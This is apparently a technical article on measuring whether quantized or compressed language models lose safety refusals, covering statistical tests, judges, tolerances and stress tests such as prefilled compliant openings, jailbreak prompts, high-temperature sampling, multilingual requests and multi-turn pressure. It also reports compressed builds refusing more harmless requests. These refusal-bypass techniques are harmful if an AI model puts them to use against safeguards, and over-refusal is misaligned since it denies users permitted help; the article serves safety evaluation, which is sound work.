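A single restart can underestimate the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's NVFP4 build a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on only 4 prompts but from the first run's on 22. They recommend restarting each compressed build more than once and reporting the largest difference. They also recommend running the original and the build in the same engine, because the effects of compression and a change of engine don't simply add up. The 9B model's FP8 build differed from the original on 51 answers in the same engine but on 47 when the original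 ran in a different one.

These floors are below 1% of answers, but they come from models that make a single choice. A chat model chooses a hundred or more tokens in a row, so a small error has many more chances to change the reply. Testers therefore have to measure a separate floor for a chat model.

Ordinary differences between engines also seem too small to explain the largest losses of refusals that Kadadekar reported. Kaya ran the 16-bit originals of two models in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp, and the compliance rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. A switch of engine could have removed more than half of a model's refusals only if it also introduced another fault, such as a wrong chat template.

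### McNemar's test on 67 changed decisions

Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift in the forced start, but with jailbreak prompts the original complied with 180 of 400 and the 4-bit build with 139, a drop of 10.3 percentage points.

| | Build complied | Build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 333 prompts on which the models agreed. If compression had no overall effect, each of the 67 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin, and the expected split would be about 34 to 33. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

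χ² = (54 − 13)² / (54 + 13) = 1681 / 67 = 25.1

Its square root is 5.0, so the split is five standard deviations from even. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least this uneven:

p = 2 × [C(67, 0) + C(67, 1) + … + C(67, 13)] / 2⁶⁷ ≈ 0.00000045

Here C(67, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 67. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version of the test needs noticeably more pairs than some alternatives to detect the same effect. With a split this uneven, however, the choice of version makes no difference.

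Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Treating the two sets of 400 replies as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the difference. Pairing lowers it to 2.0 points, because the models agree on most prompts and those prompts add no noise.

The test also separates real losses of accuracy from harmless changes in individual scores. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of scores but lost no accuracy. Another version, which kept the original weights but rounded the stored intermediate results to 8 bits, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The test flagged only the second version.

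Prompts on which both models always behave the same way take time to run and reveal no difference between them. Kübler and colleagues looked for such questions in a large benchmark by running the original model ten times with some randomness. They removed the questions on which its score never changed, which cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit build. A tester could choose harmful requests in the same way, though the refusal rate on the remaining requests would no longer describe the full list.

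A shift found by looking through many results is likely to be exaggerated. Kaya first noticed Llama's drop in compliance on a development set of 200 other prompts, where it was 14.5 points. On the same set, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than its original. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's drop shrank to 10.3 points. Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction, so the development set alone would have given an unreliable result for that model.

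### Judges and cut-off replies

Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction. After a forced start, the original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build on 24.2%, according to the judge. On 68 requests only the 4-bit build did so, and on 33 only the original did. With jailbreak prompts and no forced start, this model showed no significant shift.

The measured shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. The judge's labels give +6.2 points. Llama Guard 3, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe, gives +11.0. Kaya's blind labels give +19.4, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

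Overall, the judge rated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while Kaya rated 38.3% as harmful. Much of the gap between them comes from replies that were cut off. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many began with a disclaimer, started to comply and then broke off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the others.

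A judge that misses harmful replies equally often in both models makes a real shift look smaller:

measured shift = (share of harmful replies caught − share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × true shift

Going by Kaya's labels, the judge caught about 49% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. At those rates, a measured shift of 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14 points.

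Kaya's labels strongly support a rise in harmful replies, but the size of that rise, estimated at 19.4 points, is uncertain. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's two labels differed, and these account for 4.4 points. The rest comes from a random sample of 50 of the other 461 pairs. In the larger of the two groups sampled, each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts, so a net difference of around five pairs produces most of the estimate.

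Errors that affect one model more than the other are more dangerous, because they can make a shift appear where none exists. If a build wrote longer disclaimers than its original, more of its harmful replies would be cut off before the harmful part. Kaya found no sign of this. On 150 prompts, tripling the reply limit to 384 tokens raised the measured shift from 4.0 to 6.0 points.

Some weaknesses remain. Kaya was the only human labeller and saw the two replies to each prompt side by side. The judge was also a 4-bit build, from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B.

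Simple scoring rules can distort results more than a judge. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers to mathematics problems with two standard rules for finding the final number in a reply, and got an accuracy of 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. The stricter rule rejected hundreds of correct answers because the model wrote a dollar sign before the number. If a tester changes the scoring rule between the original and the build, the resulting difference in scores could easily exceed any effect of compression.

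### Setting a tolerance and choosing the number of prompts

When a test finds no significant difference, the two models may be equivalent, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim equivalence, a tester must state a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable difference, and show that the true shift is smaller. Under the usual method, called two one-sided tests, a compressed model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its net shift lies within the tolerance.

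Kaya set the tolerance at 5 points in either direction. By the judge's labels, the 90% interval for the change in Llama-3.2-3B's forced-start compliance was −3.0 to +3.0, so the 4-bit build passed as equivalent to the original. By Kaya's own labels, the interval was −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to show either equivalence or a difference.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) describes a rule with three verdicts. A build is equivalent if the interval lies within the tolerance, meaningfully worse if the interval lies entirely beyond it on the harmful side, and inconclusive otherwise. Inconclusive results are common. In Singh's collection of published comparisons, about 70% of those involving 2023-era volunteer builds were too small to show either equivalence within 2 points or a significant difference. The share was 78% for newer builds from a professional vendor.

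The right tolerance depends on what the model will do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its safety, uses a tolerance of 2 points because that is the smallest difference that might plausibly change a decision to deploy. Even 2 points could be too large for dangerous requests.

The number of prompts a test needs depends on the churn. Each prompt scores +1 if only the build complies, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the net shift. If the true shift is zero, the variance of the score equals the churn c, so with n prompts the standard error of the shift is √(c / n).

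The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For the interval to stay within a tolerance of m, the estimate must be at least that far from both limits. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of its true value 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing a build with no true shift, the tester therefore needs:

m = (1.645 + 1.28) × √(c / n)

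n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × c / m² ≈ 8.56 × c / m²

| Tolerance | Prompts at 10% churn | Prompts at 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | about 340 | about 620 |
| ±2 points | about 2,140 | about 3,850 |

Singh's version of the formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives only 247 and 445 prompts for a 5-point tolerance. But 0.84 allows for a 20% chance of missing on one side, and an estimate can miss on either side, so a truly equivalent build would have about a 60% chance of passing. *Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary research institute NIVEDI, splits the 20% between the two sides, as the calculation above does. A worked example for clinical trials from UC Davis Health also matches the larger figure.

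All these numbers hold only if the true shift is zero. If the build complies 2 points more often, only 3 points of the tolerance are left, and a test with 10% churn needs about 680 prompts instead of 340. Rewordings of one request don't count as separate prompts, because a model is likely to treat them alike.

Testers can't use the difficulty of the prompts to judge how many they need. Using Singh's data and formula, a typical comparison with a 2-point tolerance needed 749 questions on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It needed 2,164 on the easier MMLU, because compression changed more of the MMLU answers. A small trial run on the build being tested gives a better estimate of churn than any published figure.

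### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures are so serious that a tolerance of several points makes no sense. A company might require that a build never gives instructions for a biological weapon. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

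p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 such requests would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The limit also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, a clean result from 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2%. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so a clean result on plainly worded requests is weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

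### Harmless prompts

A build that complies with fewer jailbreaks may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may just refuse more. Kaya used two sets of harmless prompts to tell which. XSTest has 250 safe questions that can sound alarming. WildJailbreak includes 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, using elaborate role-play and similar devices.

| | Original refuses XSTest questions | Change at 4 bits | Original refuses jailbreak-style requests | Change at 4 bits |
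|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | −6.4 | 8.6% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% | −0.4 | 9.5% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | +1.2 | 21.0% | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama build refused more harmless jailbreak-style requests than the original did. It had become more likely to refuse anything written in that style, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It behaved like the original on ordinary safe questions, so a tester who used only XSTest would have missed the change.

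Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction, refusing fewer harmless jailbreak-style requests. Kaya had not planned the tests on these requests in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. The result for Llama is based on 22 changed decisions, 17 of which were new refusals.

### Whether any error of the same size would do the same

A 4-bit build differs from its original by one particular pattern of rounding errors. To find out whether the pattern matters or only its size, Kaya made 16-bit models with artificial errors of the same size as the real error E:

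- The mirrored model subtracts E from the weights instead of adding it.
- Three shuffled models use the same error values but rearrange them within each group of 64 weights.
- Three Gaussian models replace the errors with random numbers from a normal distribution.

Disturbing Llama's weights does not by itself explain why it refused more jailbreaks, because the seven models did not all refuse more too. Compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points in the six random models, with an average of −1.1, and rose by 3.7 points in the mirrored model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the change averaged +0.4 points in the random models and was −3.0 in the mirrored model, compared with +6.2 in the real build.

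Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but the real and mirrored builds differ clearly in both models. This is good evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the specific errors. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where two of the three shuffled builds lowered compliance by 6 to 7 points, so a random rearrangement can sometimes have more than half the effect of the real error. Six random builds are too few to show how often that happens.

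If the pattern matters, two builds with the same number of bits can behave differently, as Kaya's did. An AWQ build reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). In llama.cpp, Q4_K_M builds shifted neither model significantly, although they changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. By contrast, the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B fell by more than 20 points on different prompts.

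One of Kaya's GPTQ builds failed outright. Its perplexity on the original's replies was more than 10,000 times too high, so an ordinary quality check would have caught it.

The calibration text can change which compression method looks better. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five calibration samples from the same collection of text, and compared their accuracy on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the more accurate method depended on the sample. Safety results could also depend on the sample.

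### Half the rounding error

Kaya also scaled the real error up and down. In the table below, 1 is the ordinary 4-bit build, ½ is a model with half that build's error, and −1 is the mirrored model. Kaya measured the change in likelihood per token on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

| Multiple of the error | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B: change in likelihood | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: change in likelihood |
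|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| ½ | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The shifts in compliance are close to proportional to the error. Each unit of error raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by about 4.6 points and lowered Llama's by about 7.2. With half the error, Llama's perplexity rose by only 0.5%, too little for most quality checks to detect, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

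Behaviour started to change with the smallest error that Kaya tested and kept changing at much the same rate. This doesn't fit the idea that damage has no effect until it reaches a threshold and then causes a collapse. The change in likelihood stayed hidden, so only someone using the wrong test would have missed the damage. Llama also changed in the opposite direction from a loss of safety.

Likelihood is slow to react partly because, on average, no other model can predict text sampled from the original better than the original itself. The loss of likelihood therefore has its minimum at zero error, and near that minimum it grows roughly with the square of the error. Compliance has no minimum there, so it can change in proportion to the error. This argument holds only approximately here, because Kaya used the original's likeliest replies rather than random samples. Even so, halving Llama's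 error cut the loss of likelihood by a factor of nearly eight but left more than half of the shift in compliance.

The number of changed decisions across a set of prompts can rise in a straight line with compression error even if each prompt has its own threshold. If the error shifts every margin in the same direction, each decision flips once the shift exceeds its margin. When many prompts have margins spread evenly around zero, doubling the shift flips about twice as many decisions. Jailbreaks and forced starts produce this kind of spread, since the original model complies with some prompts and refuses others.

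Plain requests that a model refuses firmly could follow a different curve. Without prefill, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the 562 harmful requests and its 4-bit build with 4.3%. Most of the refusals held, and Kaya did not test how much more error they could withstand. The largest error in the study was twice that of 4-bit rounding, so the study would have missed a sudden drop in refusals beyond that point.

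## Tests that make the task harder

A patient who scores normally on a memory test may be healthy, or may be using reserve to make up for damage. Clinicians try to tell these apart with cognitive challenge tests, also called cognitive stress tests. According to *Digital Migration of the Loewenstein Acevedo Scales for Semantic Interference and Learning* (Harvey, Curiel-Cid and colleagues, 2025), these tests strain the mechanisms a person uses to compensate, which can reveal the earliest signs of disease. Similarly, a compressed model that still refuses plainly worded requests may have lost some of its safety behaviour, and testers can look for that loss by making refusal harder.

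### How LASSI-L works

The Loewenstein-Acevedo Scales for Semantic Interference and Learning, or LASSI-L, rely on proactive interference, in which something a person has just learned gets in the way of learning something similar. The test has six steps:

1. The patient reads 15 words aloud, one every four seconds. This is list A, which has five fruits, five musical instruments and five articles of clothing.
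2. The patient has 60 seconds to recall the words in any order, then tries again with the name of each category as a cue.
3. The patient reads list A again and has another cued recall. This score shows how much they can learn in good conditions.
4. The patient reads list B, which has 15 new words from the same three categories, and recalls it in the same way. Scores drop sharply because the words from list A interfere.
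5. The patient reads list B again and has another cued recall. This is the recovery trial, which shows whether a second chance is enough to overcome the interference.
6. The patient recalls list A once more and, after 20 minutes, both lists.

The tester also counts intrusions, which are words that don't belong to the list the patient is trying to recall. More than 90% of them come from the competing list. A patient who recalls few words has fewer chances to make such mistakes, so researchers often use a percentage:

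intrusion percentage = intrusions / (intrusions + correct words)

Someone who recalls six correct words and four wrong ones has an intrusion percentage of 40%.

The test works only for people who can learn list A. Harvey and colleagues note that earlier studies left out anyone who could not learn at least 11 of the list's 15 words.

### What the recovery trial detects

In *Detection of cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers changes of Alzheimer's disease*, Valles-Salgado, Gil-Moreno and colleagues (2024) gave LASSI-L to 179 patients at a Madrid hospital who had complained of memory loss but still managed everyday life. They compared each patient's scores with the ratio of two forms of amyloid in the patient's spinal fluid. A low ratio suggests that amyloid is building up in the brain.

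The most relevant patients are the 72 who had scored normally on a standard memory test. Spinal fluid results suggested amyloid in 31 of them. The table gives the average number of words they recalled.

| Trial | Without amyloid | With amyloid | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A, second cued recall | 11.3 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 0.053 |
| List B, first cued recall | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 0.219 |
| List B, second cued recall (recovery) | 9.9 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.011 |
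| Both lists after 20 minutes (out of 30) | 15.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 | 0.033 |

The first recall of list B was by far the hardest of the three cued trials, but it separated the groups least, because interference affected everyone. The recovery trial was easier and separated them better. But the gap between the groups differed only slightly from trial to trial, and the study did not test whether those differences were significant.

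A formula based on age and the delayed recall score correctly identified whether patients had amyloid in 74.9% of all 179 cases. Age accounted for part of this accuracy, since patients with amyloid were six years older on average. The study also can't show that LASSI-L finds amyloid better than ordinary memory tests do, because doctors had used the ordinary tests to help decide who should give a spinal fluid sample.

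Poor recovery also predicts who will develop dementia. In *Different aspects of failing to recover from proactive semantic interference*, Curiel Cid, Crocco and colleagues (2024) followed 89 people with mild memory impairment for an average of 26 months. Of these, 27 progressed to dementia. On the recovery trial at the start of the study, those 27 recalled 7.0 words and made 5.3 intrusions on average, while the others recalled 9.8 words and made 2.4 intrusions.

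Curiel Cid and colleagues then adjusted for age, education, general mental state, amyloid and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory. Each additional correct word was associated with a 29.5% lower rate of progression at any given time, and each additional intrusion with a 31.6% higher rate. These figures are uncertain because the model included nine variables and only 27 people progressed. In the same model, amyloid was associated with slower progression, although on its own it predicted faster progression.

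The kind of mistake can be more informative than the score. In *Semantic intrusion errors differentiate between amnestic MCI* (Curiel Cid, Vaillancourt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people with memory impairment had a blood test for a form of tau that indicates Alzheimer's disease. On the first recall of list B, people with high and low levels recalled about the same number of words (5.7 and 5.5). On the recovery trial, those with high levels recalled fewer words and made more intrusions. After adjustment for age, mental state and how well each person had learned list A, the difference in intrusions was still significant (4.1 against 2.7, p = 0.006), but the difference in correct words was not (8.8 against 9.4, p = 0.134).

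LASSI-L is far from perfect. In Harvey and colleagues' study of an unsupervised computer version, scores correctly classified 88% of people with normal cognition and 78% of those with memory impairment. Those impairments already showed on other tests, so the figures don't show how well the new version finds hidden damage.

### Dual tasks and testing the limits

Clinicians can also raise the load by asking for two things at once. In a typical dual-task test, a person walks while counting backwards in sevens. The tester measures how much worse each task goes than when the person does it alone:

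dual-task cost = (score alone − score together) / score alone

If someone gives 20 correct answers sitting down and 15 while walking, their score has dropped by 25%. A person may protect one task at the expense of the other, for example by walking more slowly to keep counting accurately, so the tester has to score both. Poor balance or weak arithmetic can also make the drop larger, even if the person has lost no reserve. The closest equivalent for a language model is an agent task, in which the model has to keep track of a job while deciding what it should and should not do.

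Testing the limits takes much longer, and few clinics have time for it. Researchers train people in a memory technique over many sessions, then make the test harder in steps, for instance by presenting the words faster, to find the best each person can do. The result depends on motivation and the ability to learn as well as on damage. A model's weights don't change with practice, so a tester can skip the training and raise the load in steps until the original model starts to fail.

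### The gap has to widen

A harder test lowers the original's score as well as the build's. The build's score under load therefore says little by itself. What matters is whether the gap between the two models grows:

gap = original's refusal rate − build's refusal rate

widening = gap under load − gap on plain requests

In this invented example, both builds look almost as good as the original on plain requests.

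| | Refuses plain requests | Refuses under load | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 80% | |
| Build A | 97% | 79% | 0 points |
| Build B | 97% | 62% | 17 points |

Build A refuses 18 points less often under load, but so does the original, so compression did not cause the drop. Build B has lost refusals, and the plain requests could not reveal the loss. The margin calculation predicts this for a build whose remaining refusals are weak.

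LASSI-L researchers apply a similar rule when they adjust the recovery score for how well a person learned list A. Someone who learned little under good conditions will also do badly under interference, and the adjustment removes the part of the difference in scores that comes from poor initial learning.

The load must leave the original model refusing enough requests for a drop in the compressed model to show, because compression can't remove refusals that the original has already lost. A tester can choose a load at which the original still refuses between a third and 90% of the requests, and set that range before testing the compressed model.

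Widening is also harder to measure than a single gap because it combines the noise of two comparisons. If the tester uses the same *n* requests in both conditions, the true gaps are small and the changes in the two conditions are unrelated, its standard error is roughly:

√((churn on plain requests + churn under load) / n)

With 400 requests and churn of 2% and 18%, the standard error is √(0.20 / 400), or 2.2 points, so the gap would have to widen by about 4.4 points to be significant. The tester also needs to measure the noise floor under the same load.

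### Prefilled replies

A prefill is one way to add load. Kaya cites *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi and colleagues (2025) found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

A likely explanation is how developers train models. In a typical training example, a harmful request is followed by a reply that refuses from its first words. Once the model has written "I can't help with", the rest of the refusal follows easily, so training does little to change how the model chooses later tokens. Training examples also rarely include a reply that begins to comply and then stops. A prefill skips the part of the reply where training had the most effect. Kaya notes that prefills also get around refusals in full-precision models.

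Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B partly meet the criterion. The 4-bit build's compliance rate was 2.7 points higher than the original's with no prefill, 6.8 points higher with two tokens of prefill and 6.2 points higher with eight. The gap therefore widened with two tokens but stayed about the same with eight.

A gap can widen in percentage points while narrowing as a ratio. The build was 2.7 times as likely as the original to comply without a prefill, but only 1.3 times as likely with an eight-token prefill. Percentage points are more useful for finding hidden losses, because they show how many extra replies went wrong. But the widening in points doesn't prove that compression damaged late refusals more than early ones. A similar loss of margin in both could produce it, because more decisions are close to the threshold between refusing and complying after a prefill.

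Another of Kaya's tests produced the opposite result. When a prefill made both Llama-3.2-3B models start their replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit build's 10.3-point drop in compliance shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant. The drop evidently came from a change in how the 4-bit build opened its replies, and the prefill set that opening in advance. A tester who used only prefills would have missed the change, so testers should use prefills in addition to free replies.

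### Repeated sampling at higher temperature

Greedy decoding hides how narrow a model's preference was, but sampling lets weak preferences show. The temperature T divides the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the reply opens with one of two tokens, one refusing and one complying, and the margin between them is m, then:

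P(complying opening) = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

Suppose compression reduces the margin on some request from 3 to 2. With greedy decoding, both models refuse. At a temperature of 1, the original opens with the complying token 4.7% of the time, and the compressed build does so 11.9% of the time. If a user asks ten times, the chance of at least one such opening is 38% with the original and 72% with the build.

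A tester can use the same formula to estimate margins without access to the model's scores. If a share p of the replies open by complying, the margin is about T × ln((1 − p) / p). This requires many replies per request when p is small, and the estimate is rough because real replies can open in more than two ways.

Raising the temperature makes refusals less consistent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate, which tracks inconsistent decisions on the same prompt, rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. But the average compliance rate across the four models was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies had become too incoherent to be harmful, so the low rate may not mean that the models refused more often.

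Larsen did not compare compressed models with their originals. Prasad and Pal did, and found that quantization did no more harm at a high temperature than at a low one. By the criterion above, raising the temperature therefore revealed no general hidden loss in the AWQ builds they tested. If those builds had kept their refusals but with much smaller margins, sampling at a high temperature should have widened the gap between them and the originals. Incoherent replies could have hidden some of the effect, because Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks.

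For this reason, testers learn more from many replies at a normal temperature than from a few at an extreme one. Testing at the settings users will run is sensible because it also gives a direct estimate of how often the build will fail in use.

### Languages other than English

The clearest evidence of a widening gap comes from tests in languages other than English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports results on the English, Korean and Arabic versions of MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful instructions. The researchers ran each instruction three times and used another language model to judge whether the replies were safe. The rows for the original models give the percentage of safe replies, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

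| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

In all six 4-bit builds, the share of safe replies fell more in Korean and in Arabic than in English. Four of the six would have passed an English test, because their English results barely changed or improved slightly. Compression to 8 bits with two other methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), had smaller effects in Korean and Arabic, between −3.6 and +1.7 points.

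The largest loss came from the GPTQ build of Llama, and it is the least trustworthy result. That build scored 34.7% on a multiple-choice safety test in English, down from 76.5%, which suggests that it was damaged in a way a basic check would have caught. Without that build, the pattern is the same but the losses are smaller. The judge could also label nonsensical or off-topic replies as invalid, so some of the lost safe replies may have become invalid rather than harmful.

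Llama's Korean results show that damage from compression can look small when the original model rarely replies safely. The original gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the instructions, so compression could lower the figure by 15.2 points at most. The GPTQ build's drop of 8.4 points was therefore a loss of more than half of the safe replies. In English, a drop of 4.6 points was a loss of about one safe reply in eighteen.

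One possible explanation is that models receive less safety training in Korean and Arabic and so refuse with smaller margins. That fits Gemma and Llama, whose original models were much less safe in those languages. The original Qwen model was almost as safe in Arabic as in English, but its GPTQ build still lost 9.1 points in Arabic and almost nothing in English. The original's Arabic refusals may have had small margins, which the refusal rate does not measure. Alternatively, the calibration text may have contained little Arabic, leaving GPTQ with little data for estimating which errors matter in that language. Measuring the original model's margins in each language would help decide between these explanations.

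### Altered chat formats

A mistake in the chat template can also make the task harder. If refusal depends partly on the template's markers, a compressed model with little reserve might stop refusing harmful requests when those markers change, even though the original model still refuses them.

Kaya reports that *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GGUF builds by writing compliant openings into the model's turn, and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. That fits the idea that small models have less reserve. But 2-bit rounding is so severe that it often reduces ordinary quality too, so the result doesn't show that a good 4-bit build has a hidden weakness. The method is also a form of prefill, which makes it hard to say how much of the effect comes from the format itself.

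A cleaner test would send both models the same requests twice, once in the correct format and once with a common formatting mistake, such as a missing system message, and check whether the gap between the models widens. It should also include harmless requests, because the mistake may make a model reply to everything with nonsense.

### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a job in several steps, often with access to tools. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) found that some compressed models pass the usual checks and then invent steps when they follow a procedure. The checks were perplexity, accuracy on a general knowledge test, and the similarity of the model's internal outputs to the original's. These measure quality rather than safety, and none of them covered refusals.

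Kennedy and Kennedy's test gives the model two written procedures, each with ten steps in order and an eleventh that applies only under a certain condition. The model has to list the exact steps of one procedure while ignoring the other. Kennedy and Kennedy count a step in the model's answer as invented if it belongs to other procedures in their collection. Each build of Mistral and Llama answered 144 such queries, and each build of Qwen answered fewer.

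Most of their compressed models used low-rank compression, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones and discards its weakest patterns. They compared these models with pruned models whose perplexity had risen by a similar amount. The last column gives the increase in invented steps per query over the original model, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Compression | Rise in perplexity | Extra invented steps |
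|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, mild | 7% | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, stronger | 20% | 2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral 7B | Pruned | 18% | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, mild | 9% | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, stronger | 29% | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pruned | 29% | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 17% | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
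| Qwen3-8B | Pruned | 17% | 0.00 |

The mild Mistral build's perplexity rose by only 7%, but it added almost two false steps to every answer. The pruned build's perplexity rose more than twice as much, yet it added none. The rise in perplexity, which shows how much compression hurt text prediction, was evidently a poor guide to how well the model could follow a procedure.

The evidence that such builds pass the usual checks is weaker than the paper's title implies. Kennedy and Kennedy treat a rise in perplexity of up to 15% as acceptable. The stronger Llama build exceeded that limit, and the mild one barely invented anything. They count the Qwen build as acceptable although its perplexity rose by 17%, so Mistral is the only clear example among the three models.

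The results also apply mainly to low-rank compression, which is much less common than quantization. One quantized build passed the test despite having more perplexity damage than a low-rank build that failed. When Kennedy and Kennedy quantized more severely, so that the weight error was about as large as in the failing build, the model invented an extra 0.10 steps per query (0.03 to 0.20). The effect is small, but it suggests that quantized builds can also be affected.

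The test's design closely resembles that of LASSI-L. The model has to reproduce one list while a similar list competes with it, and an invented step is much like an intrusion. But every query included the competing procedure, so the results don't show whether the competition caused the errors. Running the same queries with only the correct procedure would show whether the gap widens when the competing one is present.

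An agent that invents a step in a maintenance procedure could cause an accident, but that error does not show whether the agent would refuse a criminal task. Refusal is hard to test in agents because a model may fail to do harm through incompetence alone. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of models trained to reason more briefly, used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. The paper reports AgentHarm results only for sufficiently capable models, because smaller ones often score near zero through inability rather than refusal.

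A compressed build that has lost the ability to use tools could likewise look safer than its original. A tester can check for this with harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the build fails those as well, its low score on harmful tasks isn't evidence of safety.

### A proposed recovery test

None of the model tests above measures recovery, the part of LASSI-L that best separated patients with normal scores on an ordinary test. The test below, which is only a proposal, checks whether a build returns to refusing after a conversation has pushed it towards compliance.

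1. **Plain requests.** The tester sends harmful requests with no earlier conversation and keeps those that the original refuses consistently. This corresponds to learning list A, and to leaving out people who could not learn it.
2. **Pressure.** The tester puts a fixed conversation that leans towards compliance before a new request on the same subject. This corresponds to the first recall of list B.
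3. **Recovery.** The conversation continues with a third request, which is plainly worded and adds no further pressure. This corresponds to the second recall of list B.
4. **Delay.** The tester adds several turns of harmless conversation about something else, then one more plain request.

The tester should give both models the same earlier conversation, including the replies attributed to the model. If each model wrote its own replies, a single early compliance would stay in that model's context and could affect everything that followed. The tester should also run a harmless conversation of the same length, because a long context might weaken refusals even without pressure. The recovery step should include harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

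The main result in this invented example is that the gap between the original and compressed models widens from the plain requests to the recovery step. The pressure affects both models, but only the original recovers.

| Step | Original refuses | Build refuses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Pressure | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Recovery | 95% | 78% | 17 points |

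The tester should also count carry-over, meaning replies that return to the earlier subject instead of dealing with the new request. Carry-over is the equivalent of intrusions, which distinguished patients even when the number of correct words did not.

The closest existing data come from Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 139*, a self-published study of 10,600 conversations with four models at up to six levels of quantization. It includes 1,000 conversations that test whether refusals persist under repeated pressure. Versions with fewer bits were generally more likely to stop refusing, but the pressure did not consistently increase the effect of compression. Agreement between labelling methods was little better than chance (kappa of 0.10), so the labels are too unreliable to settle the question.

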